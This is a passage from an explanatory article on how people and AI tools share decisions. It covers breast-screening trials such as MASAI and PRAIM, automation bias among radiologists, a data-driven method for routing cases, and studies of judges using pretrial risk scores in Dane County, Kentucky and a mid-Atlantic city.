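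Time spent with the tool may also matter. The radiologists in the experiment used the AI for at most a few sessions, while those at the eight sites worked with their tool for years. The 30% rejection rate in the first year could reflect the same neglect that Agarwal and colleagues measured, and the rate could have fallen later because radiologists corrected it. They could equally have come to accept too many flags. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many of the rejected flags were real clots.

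The tools also gave different kinds of advice. A clot alert points to a particular place in an artery that the radiologist can check, while a 40% probability of a lung abnormality doesn't show where to look. The experiment also used old cases, so rejecting a prediction could not hurt a patient or lead to a lawsuit.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each case, given how radiologists actually used the AI's predictions. For most cases, the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely a radiologist with the AI's help. If training could teach radiologists to combine the AI's evidence with their own correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists working with the AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's authors, told RSNA (2025), a radiologists' society, that the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol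 have argued for clearly separating the roles of radiologists and AI.

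## Breast screening: AI in place of one of two readers

European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) because the second reader catches cancers that the first misses. Only about six in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so the second reading takes a lot of specialists' time for each extra cancer found. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. Several programmes have therefore tested whether AI can do part of the second reader's work.

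### Two readers and a consensus conference

In Germany the two radiologists first read the mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. ("Recall" has this meaning throughout breast screening, not the statistical one used for the consultation tool CAT.)

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for 201,079 German women whose readers worked without AI. Conferences discussed 10.9% of these women and recalled 3.8%, and 0.6% had cancer. The two readers therefore agreed that nothing was wrong in about 89% of cases. Their overall agreement was higher, because the conferences also covered cases both had flagged. If both readers had flagged the same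 half of the cases discussed, they would have agreed on 94.5% of mammograms, with a kappa of about 0.64.

In double reading, the two readers do not always judge independently. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the second reader can see the first reader's verdict in Skåne, the region of southern Sweden that hosted the largest trial. High agreement between those readers may partly reflect deference, as it may when a reader can see an AI tool's output.

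A second reader finds more cancers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers four years of screening in southern Denmark. The first reader alone found 63.7% of the cancers diagnosed within two years, and double reading found 73.9%, with almost no change in false alarms. Any replacement for the second reader has to match that gain of about ten percentage points.

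### An extra reader in Hungary, a replacement in Stockholm's trial

The most cautious design keeps both human readers. Ng and colleagues reported in 2023 on a Hungarian rollout in three phases: a pilot at one centre, a wider pilot at several, and then live use. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, and the AI acted as an extra reader that could add a recall by sending a case for another human review.

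The live phase covered 15,953 women. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, put the gain in detected cancers at 4% to 5% for this rollout and a similar Swedish study. Eisemann and colleagues describe most of the extra Hungarian cancers as aggressive, but Hernström and colleagues describe the extra cancers in the two studies as roughly half invasive and half in situ, meaning still confined to where they began. The Hungarian design is good for finding out what a tool adds, but it gives radiologists more work.

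The Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested the direct replacement of one radiologist with AI in 55,581 women. Two radiologists and the AI assessed the same women, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI's result while reading. Automation bias therefore cannot explain the result of the first readings.

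### How the MASAI trial routes a mammogram

The larger Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI differently, to decide whether one or two people would read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One person read each mammogram scoring 1 to 9, and two people read each one scoring 10. The developers had calibrated the system so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10.

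The radiologist saw the score from the start, in the list of waiting cases and beside the image. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas. Radiologists were instructed to read the image first and switch on the marks at the end. If the score was 10, a second radiologist then read the mammogram and could see the first one's verdict. Either could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. Only radiologists could recall or clear a woman.

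The AI still had a large influence, because its score determined whether a second person read the mammogram. More than nine in ten women had only one reader, so their mammograms no longer provided a comparison between readers. A programme that adopted this system permanently would need to keep giving a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to two independent readers to know how consistent its staff were.

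Lång and colleagues published the results by score for the first 80,000 women in the trial, about half of whom were in the AI group.

| AI score | Human readers | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,080 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | About 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | About 14 |

The scores clearly separated women by risk, but the table somewhat overstates the separation. Low-scoring mammograms had only one reader, who knew that the score was low, so some cancers may have gone unnoticed. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, are a better check. In earlier studies of the same software version, only about 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, so more than half of the women with them would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule.

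The routing also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave 93.5% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the version in MASAI. The share of interval cancers scoring 10 hardly changed. Installing an update may therefore change which women get a second reader, even if the clinic's rules stay the same.

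MASAI had a stage gate after 80,000 women had enrolled. The researchers could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, from the programme's usual 5. The rate was 6.1, so the trial passed. The gate was lenient, because the AI group could have found a third fewer cancers than usual and still passed. It also came late, when four fifths of the planned participants had enrolled.

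### More cancers found, and fewer readings

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
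|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported system therefore narrowly passed the test, but the trial did not establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states the 12% reduction as a finding.

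The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs some care too. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which gives:

sensitivity with AI = 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

sensitivity without AI = 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group. Chance may account for some of the remaining 65, but without AI most would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. A woman whose cancer would never have troubled her gains nothing from treatment, yet her diagnosis still raises the measured sensitivity.

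Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance about this overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in the least aggressive grade of the most common in situ cancer. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, says the extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right, since the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). The next screening rounds will provide better evidence, because real early detection should leave fewer advanced cancers to find.

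The 44% cut in reading work is the firmest result. It comes almost entirely from dropping the second reading for women with low AI scores, and it includes readings at consensus meetings. Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would refer more cases to these meetings, but the rate was almost the same with AI (3.8%) as without it (3.7%). They counted readings but did not time them. Assuming a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, they estimate that the reduction for the first 80,000 women would save one radiologist 4.6 months.

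Results from routine use show the same pattern. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, and reading workload fell by 33.5%. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

### Overriding the highest scores

MASAI's software labelled the riskiest 655 mammograms, about 1.2% of the total, as "extra high risk". Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% and cleared the other 400 or so despite the label.

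Radiologists overrode 61% of the tool's most confident warnings, and the outcomes suggest that most of these overrides were correct. There were about 82 interval cancers in the whole AI group. Even if all of them had occurred in the 400 women whose warnings they overrode, radiologists would have been right about the other 318, or 80%. They were also good at choosing whom to recall, since 136 of the 189 extra-high-risk women they recalled in the first part of the trial had cancer.

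However, missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman. At the ten-to-one weighting used earlier, these overrides did more harm than good if more than about 36 of the 400 women had cancer. That remains possible, because there were 82 interval cancers in total. Some of these women may also have had slow-growing cancers that only the next screening would find.

### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist has decided

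Germany's PRAIM study added AI while keeping both readers. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each mammogram, the 119 radiologists chose whether to use viewing software with AI. Eisemann and colleagues put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers had used the AI software. Some of the paper's authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

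Vara's system tagged more than half of the mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. It also had a "safety net" for a small number of highly suspicious mammograms. If a radiologist marked one of these as unsuspicious, the system displayed an alert showing the area of concern, with a prompt to reconsider that the radiologist could accept or reject.

| Stage of the safety net | Mammograms |
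|---|---|
| AI found the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alert appeared after a radiologist had marked it unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. The acceptance rate shows how often an alert changed a radiologist's mind, because the radiologist had already given an answer before the alert appeared. In MASAI, nobody recorded what the radiologist would have thought without the score.

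Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may overstate the effect, since each alert follows one radiologist's reading and the other reader might have flagged the same woman. The 1,156 rejected alerts are a larger uncertainty, because each was either a sensible override or a missed cancer. The researchers plan to find out which from two to three years of follow-up.

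The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Adjusted recall rates were similar. These results depend heavily on the adjustment. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the raw recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists had used the software selectively. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI viewer lacked a zoom function for much of the study, and notes made in one viewer did not display properly in the other during conferences. The harder cases therefore tended to fall into the group without AI. The researchers changed their analysis plan to compare mammograms with the same AI tag and the same pair of readers,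 giving most weight to those that could easily have gone into either group. This was a reasonable correction, though a randomised trial would not have needed it.

In PRAIM, more than half of the adjusted increase in cancer detection came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI, where most of the extra cancers were invasive.

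### Whether wrong advice would get through

In the 2023 mammogram experiment described at the start, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. This group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, and Dratsch was surprised that the suggestions affected them so much. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports that moderately experienced readers did little better than beginners, rating 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong.

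These percentages compare different mammograms, so some of the gap may be because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read. A later experiment avoided this problem by having nine readers assess the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false AI findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. The experiment suggests that the effect depends on the task, but it had too few readers in each group to show that experts are immune.

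MASAI and PRAIM both had some protection against false alarms. Radiologists were supposed to look at the image before seeing the AI's marks or alert, and they rejected much of its advice. Specificity in MASAI was the same with and without AI, so unnecessary recalls did not become more common.

False reassurance is harder to prevent, because radiologists in both studies could see the AI's low-risk rating before they looked at the mammogram. This was deliberate in MASAI, where Lång and colleagues expected that knowing the risk would help readers raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes the same mechanism as a possible problem, since sorting cases by risk can change a radiologist's threshold without their noticing. Practice may make this worse, because radiologists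 working through MASAI's high-risk list found cancer in only one of every 14 women and so constantly dismissed the tool's warnings, but they almost never saw that a low score was wrong.

The software in PRAIM assessed every mammogram, including those that radiologists read without the AI viewer. The data therefore allow a rough check by comparing what radiologists found with and without the viewer among mammograms tagged "normal".

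| Mammograms tagged "normal" | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Readers with the AI viewer found cancers in these mammograms little more than half as often as readers without it. The gap is only weak evidence of false reassurance. Chance alone would produce one this large roughly one time in twenty, the groups were not random, and some radiologists saw the tag before switching to other software. Readers with the viewer also recalled slightly more of these women, whereas false reassurance would be expected to reduce recalls. If the gap is real, it amounts to about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after safety-net alerts.

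MASAI provides a stronger safeguard by measuring interval cancers in randomised groups. If low scores had led radiologists to miss many cancers, those cancers should have appeared later and raised the interval-cancer rate. The trial's main result therefore includes any harm from automation bias, although the trial did not prevent the bias. That result covers 16 radiologists over 20 months, and Lång and colleagues warn that people could rely on the tool more once they believe it is safe.

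### Choosing which cases need a person

MASAI's designers used their own judgement to set the rule that a score of 10 gets a second reader. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to derive such rules from data. Two of the three economists also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, but they tested this method on fact-checking, where ordinary people judged whether statements were true.

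The method needs a tool whose probabilities are calibrated, so that of all the statements it rates 80% likely to be true, 80% are true. Call this probability *x*. If the tool decides alone, it picks the likelier answer:

tool's accuracy = the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*

The second quantity is *V*(*x*), the share of cases people get right when they see the tool's probability *x* and then decide. Researchers estimate it by showing people the tool's probabilities and checking their answers. The tool should decide the cases where its own accuracy is higher than *V*(*x*), and a person should decide the rest. The estimates here come from the first experiment, in which 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

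| AI's probability that the statement is true | Tool alone | Person who sees the probability | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% correct | 73% correct | Tool |
| 57% | 57% correct | 64% correct | Person |
| 81% | 81% correct | 79% correct | Tool |

Below 33% and above 69%, people would have done better by following the tool, but they overrode it too often. Between those thresholds, the tool's accuracy was close to chance, and people could improve on it by looking up the answer.

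The shape of *V* also shows whether to reveal the tool's probability in the cases left to people. Suppose half of those cases have a probability of 20% and half have 80%, and people who see these numbers get 75% right. If the numbers are hidden, people know only that the average is 50% and get 62% right, so revealing them is better. This holds whenever *V* is convex, meaning that accuracy at the average of two probabilities is never higher than the average of the accuracies at those probabilities. Convexity can fail if confident advice makes people stop checking. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the tool was certain than when it was undecided, but this reduction was too small to make hiding the advice worthwhile.

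A second experiment tested five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| Tool decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| Tool decides confident cases, people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% |

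The tool alone would have got 73.3% right. Dividing the cases between the tool and people therefore beat either alone, but showing people the advice on the remaining cases added almost nothing. The method's predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of each result. Advice helped much more when people had to make every decision, and a three-level signal worked as well as an exact probability.

Using *V* from the original participants, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the accuracy of decisions made with a better tool, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The tool alone would get 86.4% of cases right. The best division of cases between people and the tool would get 86.7% right, with people deciding 13.9% of cases instead of 45.5%. If people saw the tool's advice but made every final decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

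A screening programme could not copy these dividing lines. The participants overrated their own information, while the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment mainly gave the AI too little weight, so *V* has to be estimated from the people who will do the work. The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That assumption may not hold in radiology, where the person and the tool examine the same image and the same cases can be difficult for both. The method also doesn't cover systems in which the person answers first, such as PRAIM's safety net.

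The measure of success would also have to change. More than 99% of screened women have no cancer, so a rule that maximised correct answers could do very well by clearing everyone. The method allows other goals, and PRAIM's figures show the trade-off if a programme let the AI close every case tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues estimate that this would cut reading work by 56.7% and still leave detection 16.7% higher than without AI. Among readers who used the AI viewer, it would have spared 1,885 healthy women a recall and missed 20 cancers, or 94 unnecessary recalls avoided for each cancer missed. Among readers who did not use the viewer, the figure is 45. If the "normal" tag made readers who used the viewer less watchful, their results would understate how many cancers the programme would miss by removing readers from those cases.

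## Pretrial risk scores and the judges who receive them

Many US judges receive a risk score before deciding whether to release or jail someone awaiting trial. Anyone who wants to know whether the score helps has to deal with a gap in the evidence. Court records show when someone a judge released goes on to commit a crime, but nothing shows whether someone a judge jailed would have stayed out of trouble and come back for trial. Courts therefore learn less from their mistakes than breast screening programmes, which eventually find out about some missed cancers because the women fall ill.

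### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points scale that separately predicts whether a person will miss a court date, be arrested for a new crime, or be arrested for a new violent crime. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which promotes the tool, lists nine inputs: the person's age, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not inputs. A pending charge counts towards all three predictions, while a court date missed more than two years ago counts towards only one.

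Software converts the points for missed court dates and for new arrests into a separate score for each, from 1 to 6, with 6 the riskiest. It reports violent crime only as a flag, present or absent. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand or combine them into one number. The judge's report must also show the result for each input, so a judge can see whether a high score comes from a long record or from a few recent missed hearings.

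A table linking the scores to conditions of release turns them into a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* tells each area to develop its own table, so two counties can give the same person identical scores but different recommendations. The judge may be stricter or more lenient than the recommendation. According to Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, judges there also consider the arguments of the prosecution and defence and the person's circumstances.

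The scores predict better in some places than in others. In Fulton County, Georgia, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that each extra point on the new-arrest scale is associated with 51% higher odds of an arrest, so the odds at a score of 6 are about eight times those at a score of 1. In South Dakota, Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) rated the same scale only fair and found that the other scale could not distinguish people likely to miss court from people unlikely to. Both scales predicted less well there for Native American people than for white people.

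### A trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the PSA in a randomised trial. At a defendant's first hearing, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. The county's formula combines the PSA scores with other information, such as local resources, to recommend one or the other. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. Whether the judge received the PSA was random in each case. The same judge decided cases with and without it, so differences in strictness between judges do not affect the comparison.

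The researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it, so those cases work like a silent run alongside the visible one, as in the Kenyan clinics. The counts come from an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
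| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Only the algorithm chose cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with the algorithm's recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The share of people who got cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it, but the score changed who got it. With the score, the judge imposed cash bail more often when the algorithm recommended it (52% of cases, against 43% without the score) and less often when it recommended a signature bond (11% against 15%).

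The small rise in agreement also limits how much the score could have helped. If no judge moved away from the recommendation after seeing it, the score changed about 5.6% of decisions. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by only about 5.6 percentage points.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

To count the judge's mistakes, the researchers needed to know what each defendant would have done on a signature bond, but they could observe this only for defendants who got one. Most of the others were in jail or had paid a deposit they could lose, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

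The table shows an invented trial with 1,000 defendants in each group.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later arrested | 180 | 170 |
| Signature bond, not arrested | 570 | 580 |
| Cash bail, would have been arrested on a signature bond | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cash bail, would not have been arrested on a signature bond | Unknown | Unknown |
| All cash bail | 250 | 250 |

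The first row counts wrong releases, which fell by 10. The fourth row counts unnecessary cash bail, and no record can fill it in. But random assignment makes the two groups alike, so about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that number is 720. Then 720 − 570 = 150 people got cash bail unnecessarily without the score, and 720 − 580 = 140 did with it. If the number is 800, the results are 230 and 220. The total stays unknown, but unnecessary cash bail fell by 10 in either case. In general,

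change in mistakes = change in wrong releases − *w* × change in right releases

where *w* is how much an unnecessary cash bail counts compared with a wrong release. Everything on the right can be observed. The method requires that defendants do not know whether the judge saw a score, since that knowledge might affect how they behave.

The algorithm never decided a case alone in the trial, so the researchers had to compare it with the judge indirectly. When both choose the same option, they are both right or both wrong, so the comparison depends on the cases where they disagree. Without seeing the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, and the researchers could see how those people behaved. The judge imposed cash bail on another 89 for whom the algorithm recommended signature bonds, and how they would have behaved on those bonds is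 unknown. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results that these unknown outcomes allow. For example, if more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, whatever the other 89 would have done. Combining both randomised groups narrows the range of possible results further.

### No measurable gain from the score

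For new arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judge's overall mistakes, wrong releases or unnecessary cash bail, and they describe these estimates as relatively precise. Access to the recommendations also did not clearly improve the judge's choice of which ones to override. Agreement rose without a measurable improvement in accuracy, so a project team that tracked only agreement would have reported progress.

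The algorithm alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in wrong releases. The judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a wrong release. At lower weights, including when the two errors count equally, the data do not show which was better. The abstract's claim that replacing the judge worsens performance is therefore a little too strong for new arrests, though the earlier version reports that the algorithm also made more mistakes overall on missed court dates and violent arrests.

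Much of this result may reflect the county's formula rather than the PSA's predictions. The formula recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. A more lenient formula using the same scores would have recommended cash bail unnecessarily less often, but it would also have wrongly recommended release more often.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that is now well behind the leading ones. It was also harsher than the judge. That test is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole case file.

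A search of the data for a better way to use the score suggested showing it only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales. Even that would have reduced mistakes by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the paper presents them as an illustration of the method. The judge saw scores in half of the cases and may have applied lessons from them to the other half, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The trial covers one county, and the results could have been different with a judge who knew less or took the recommendations more seriously.

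### Kentucky's recommendations and reasons

The Dane County judge could ignore the score without explanation. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score and recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could still set money bail for these defendants but had to give a reason.

Kentucky's scale had 12 questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points: 7 for a new charge while another case was pending, 2 for not having had a verified local address for a year, 2 for earlier misdemeanours and 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. A defendant with all four scored 13, the top of the moderate range. One more point, for having no verified means of support, would have made the defendant high-risk and removed the recommendation. Judges saw only the category, not the score.

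Just before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges waived money bail in only 32% of those. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the actual rise was 4 points. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform, also found that its effects faded as judges returned to their earlier habits, so an evaluation of Kentucky's first few months would have overstated the lasting effect. By contrast, radiologists rejected fewer of the clot detector's flags after the first year.

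The law changed bail decisions more than it changed releases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that decisions to set no money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of these defendants would presumably have paid bail and been released anyway, so the change saved them money without adding to the number released.

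Judges already saw the same risk categories before June 2011, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Albright compared the change in bail decisions for defendants just below the cut-off, who gained a recommendation, with the change for those just above it, who did not. The recommendation increased lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30% to 40% according to the current version of the paper, and by 50% according to the 2024 version.

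Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation. Judges have a reason to be harsh because the public can see when someone they release commits a violent crime, but not when they detain someone unnecessarily. If the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame for the crime. The duty to give reasons could have had a similar effect by making it more work to set money bail than to follow the recommendation. Because the law introduced both together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

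The recommendations also increased a racial difference, because Black defendants gained less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with the same score. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges. Judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations.

Suppose judges in two counties each release 32% of low-risk defendants without money bail, whatever their race. After the reform, they release 50% in the first county and 36% in the second. If 70% of the state's white defendants and 30% of its Black defendants are in the first county, the statewide rates become 45.8% for white defendants and 40.2% for Black defendants. A court that checked each judge separately for unequal treatment would miss this new 5.6-point gap, because each judge still treats the two groups alike.

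### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Kentucky's low compliance would matter little if judges were overriding the right recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges did so in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The city's own risk tool recommended detention for the 16% of cases with the highest new-arrest score. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

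A judge can override a tool because they assess the defendant's risk differently, or because they generally prefer to release more or fewer people. To isolate the first reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct among those defendants with the misconduct expected if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or getting arrested before the case ended.

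The selective labels problem recurs here, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and their outcomes if released are unknown. The city assigned judges to cases by shift, which was close to random, so the outcomes of people released by lenient judges could fill the gap. Suppose that among people with low scores, a judge who releases 80% sees misconduct from 15% of them, one who releases 90% sees 17%, and one who releases 95% sees 18%. Extending the line gives an estimate of 19% for a judge who releases everyone.

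By this method, judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by choosing overrides at random. The 2025 journal version has the same main result.

These shares depend on extending the line correctly. With no assumptions about how detained people would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The extension is fairly short because many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants. Other ways of drawing the line also gave similar results. Estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably, so the city could not use this study to decide which judges should keep the power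 to override.

The override rate would not help it choose either, because the two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for similar-looking defendants. They also had similar release rates, political affiliations and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The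 better judges set money bail less often and used conditions such as counselling or treatment more often. This evidence is suggestive, since the researchers could not randomly assign judges to different ways of thinking.

The city's results can be reconciled with those from Dane County, where the algorithm alone did no better than the judge and resulted in more unnecessary cash bail. The Dane County comparison included the county's harsher policy, while the city study held the release rate fixed. The tools and judges also differed. A judge can predict risk less well than a score and still order fewer unnecessary detentions than would result from following a strict recommendation based on it.

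### How much freedom judges should have

The best argument for overrides is that a short list of inputs leaves out facts that matter. In one report from the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended releasing a homeless person with regular reporting. A court officer had added that the person showed signs of mental illness, might threaten a victim or witness, and was already on release for similar charges. A judge who ignored these facts because the tool didn't score them would be doing the job badly. In Pennington County, one of the PSA's scales could not predict missed court dates, so judges there would have little reason to follow it on that question.

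Another argument concerns fairness to individuals. If police arrest 40% of people with a certain score, the other 60% get the same score despite staying out of trouble. A hearing gives defendants a chance to show that they belong to the 60%. In the mid-Atlantic city this chance was slight, because judges generally decided from the report before a hearing of under five minutes, and defence lawyers offered only perfunctory information. The finding that most overrides did harm may therefore not apply to courts where judges hear proper arguments.

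People with the same record can get different treatment depending on the judge. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A federal court held the county's cash-bail system unconstitutional because, in practice, individual judges' decisions were arbitrary. Unequal use of the same recommendation can also widen a racial gap, as it did in Kentucky. Overrides make decisions more accurate only if more than half of them are right.

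Requiring judges to give reasons is a compromise between these positions, because judges keep their discretion but there is a record of how they used it. If the reasons are specific, such as a treatment place, a court can check whether people released for that reason do better than their scores predict. A stock phrase such as "flight risk" is too vague to check. Even with specific reasons, a court can follow up only the people whom a judge released against the recommendation, not those whom a judge detained against it.

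### Do people and tools together beat the better of the two?

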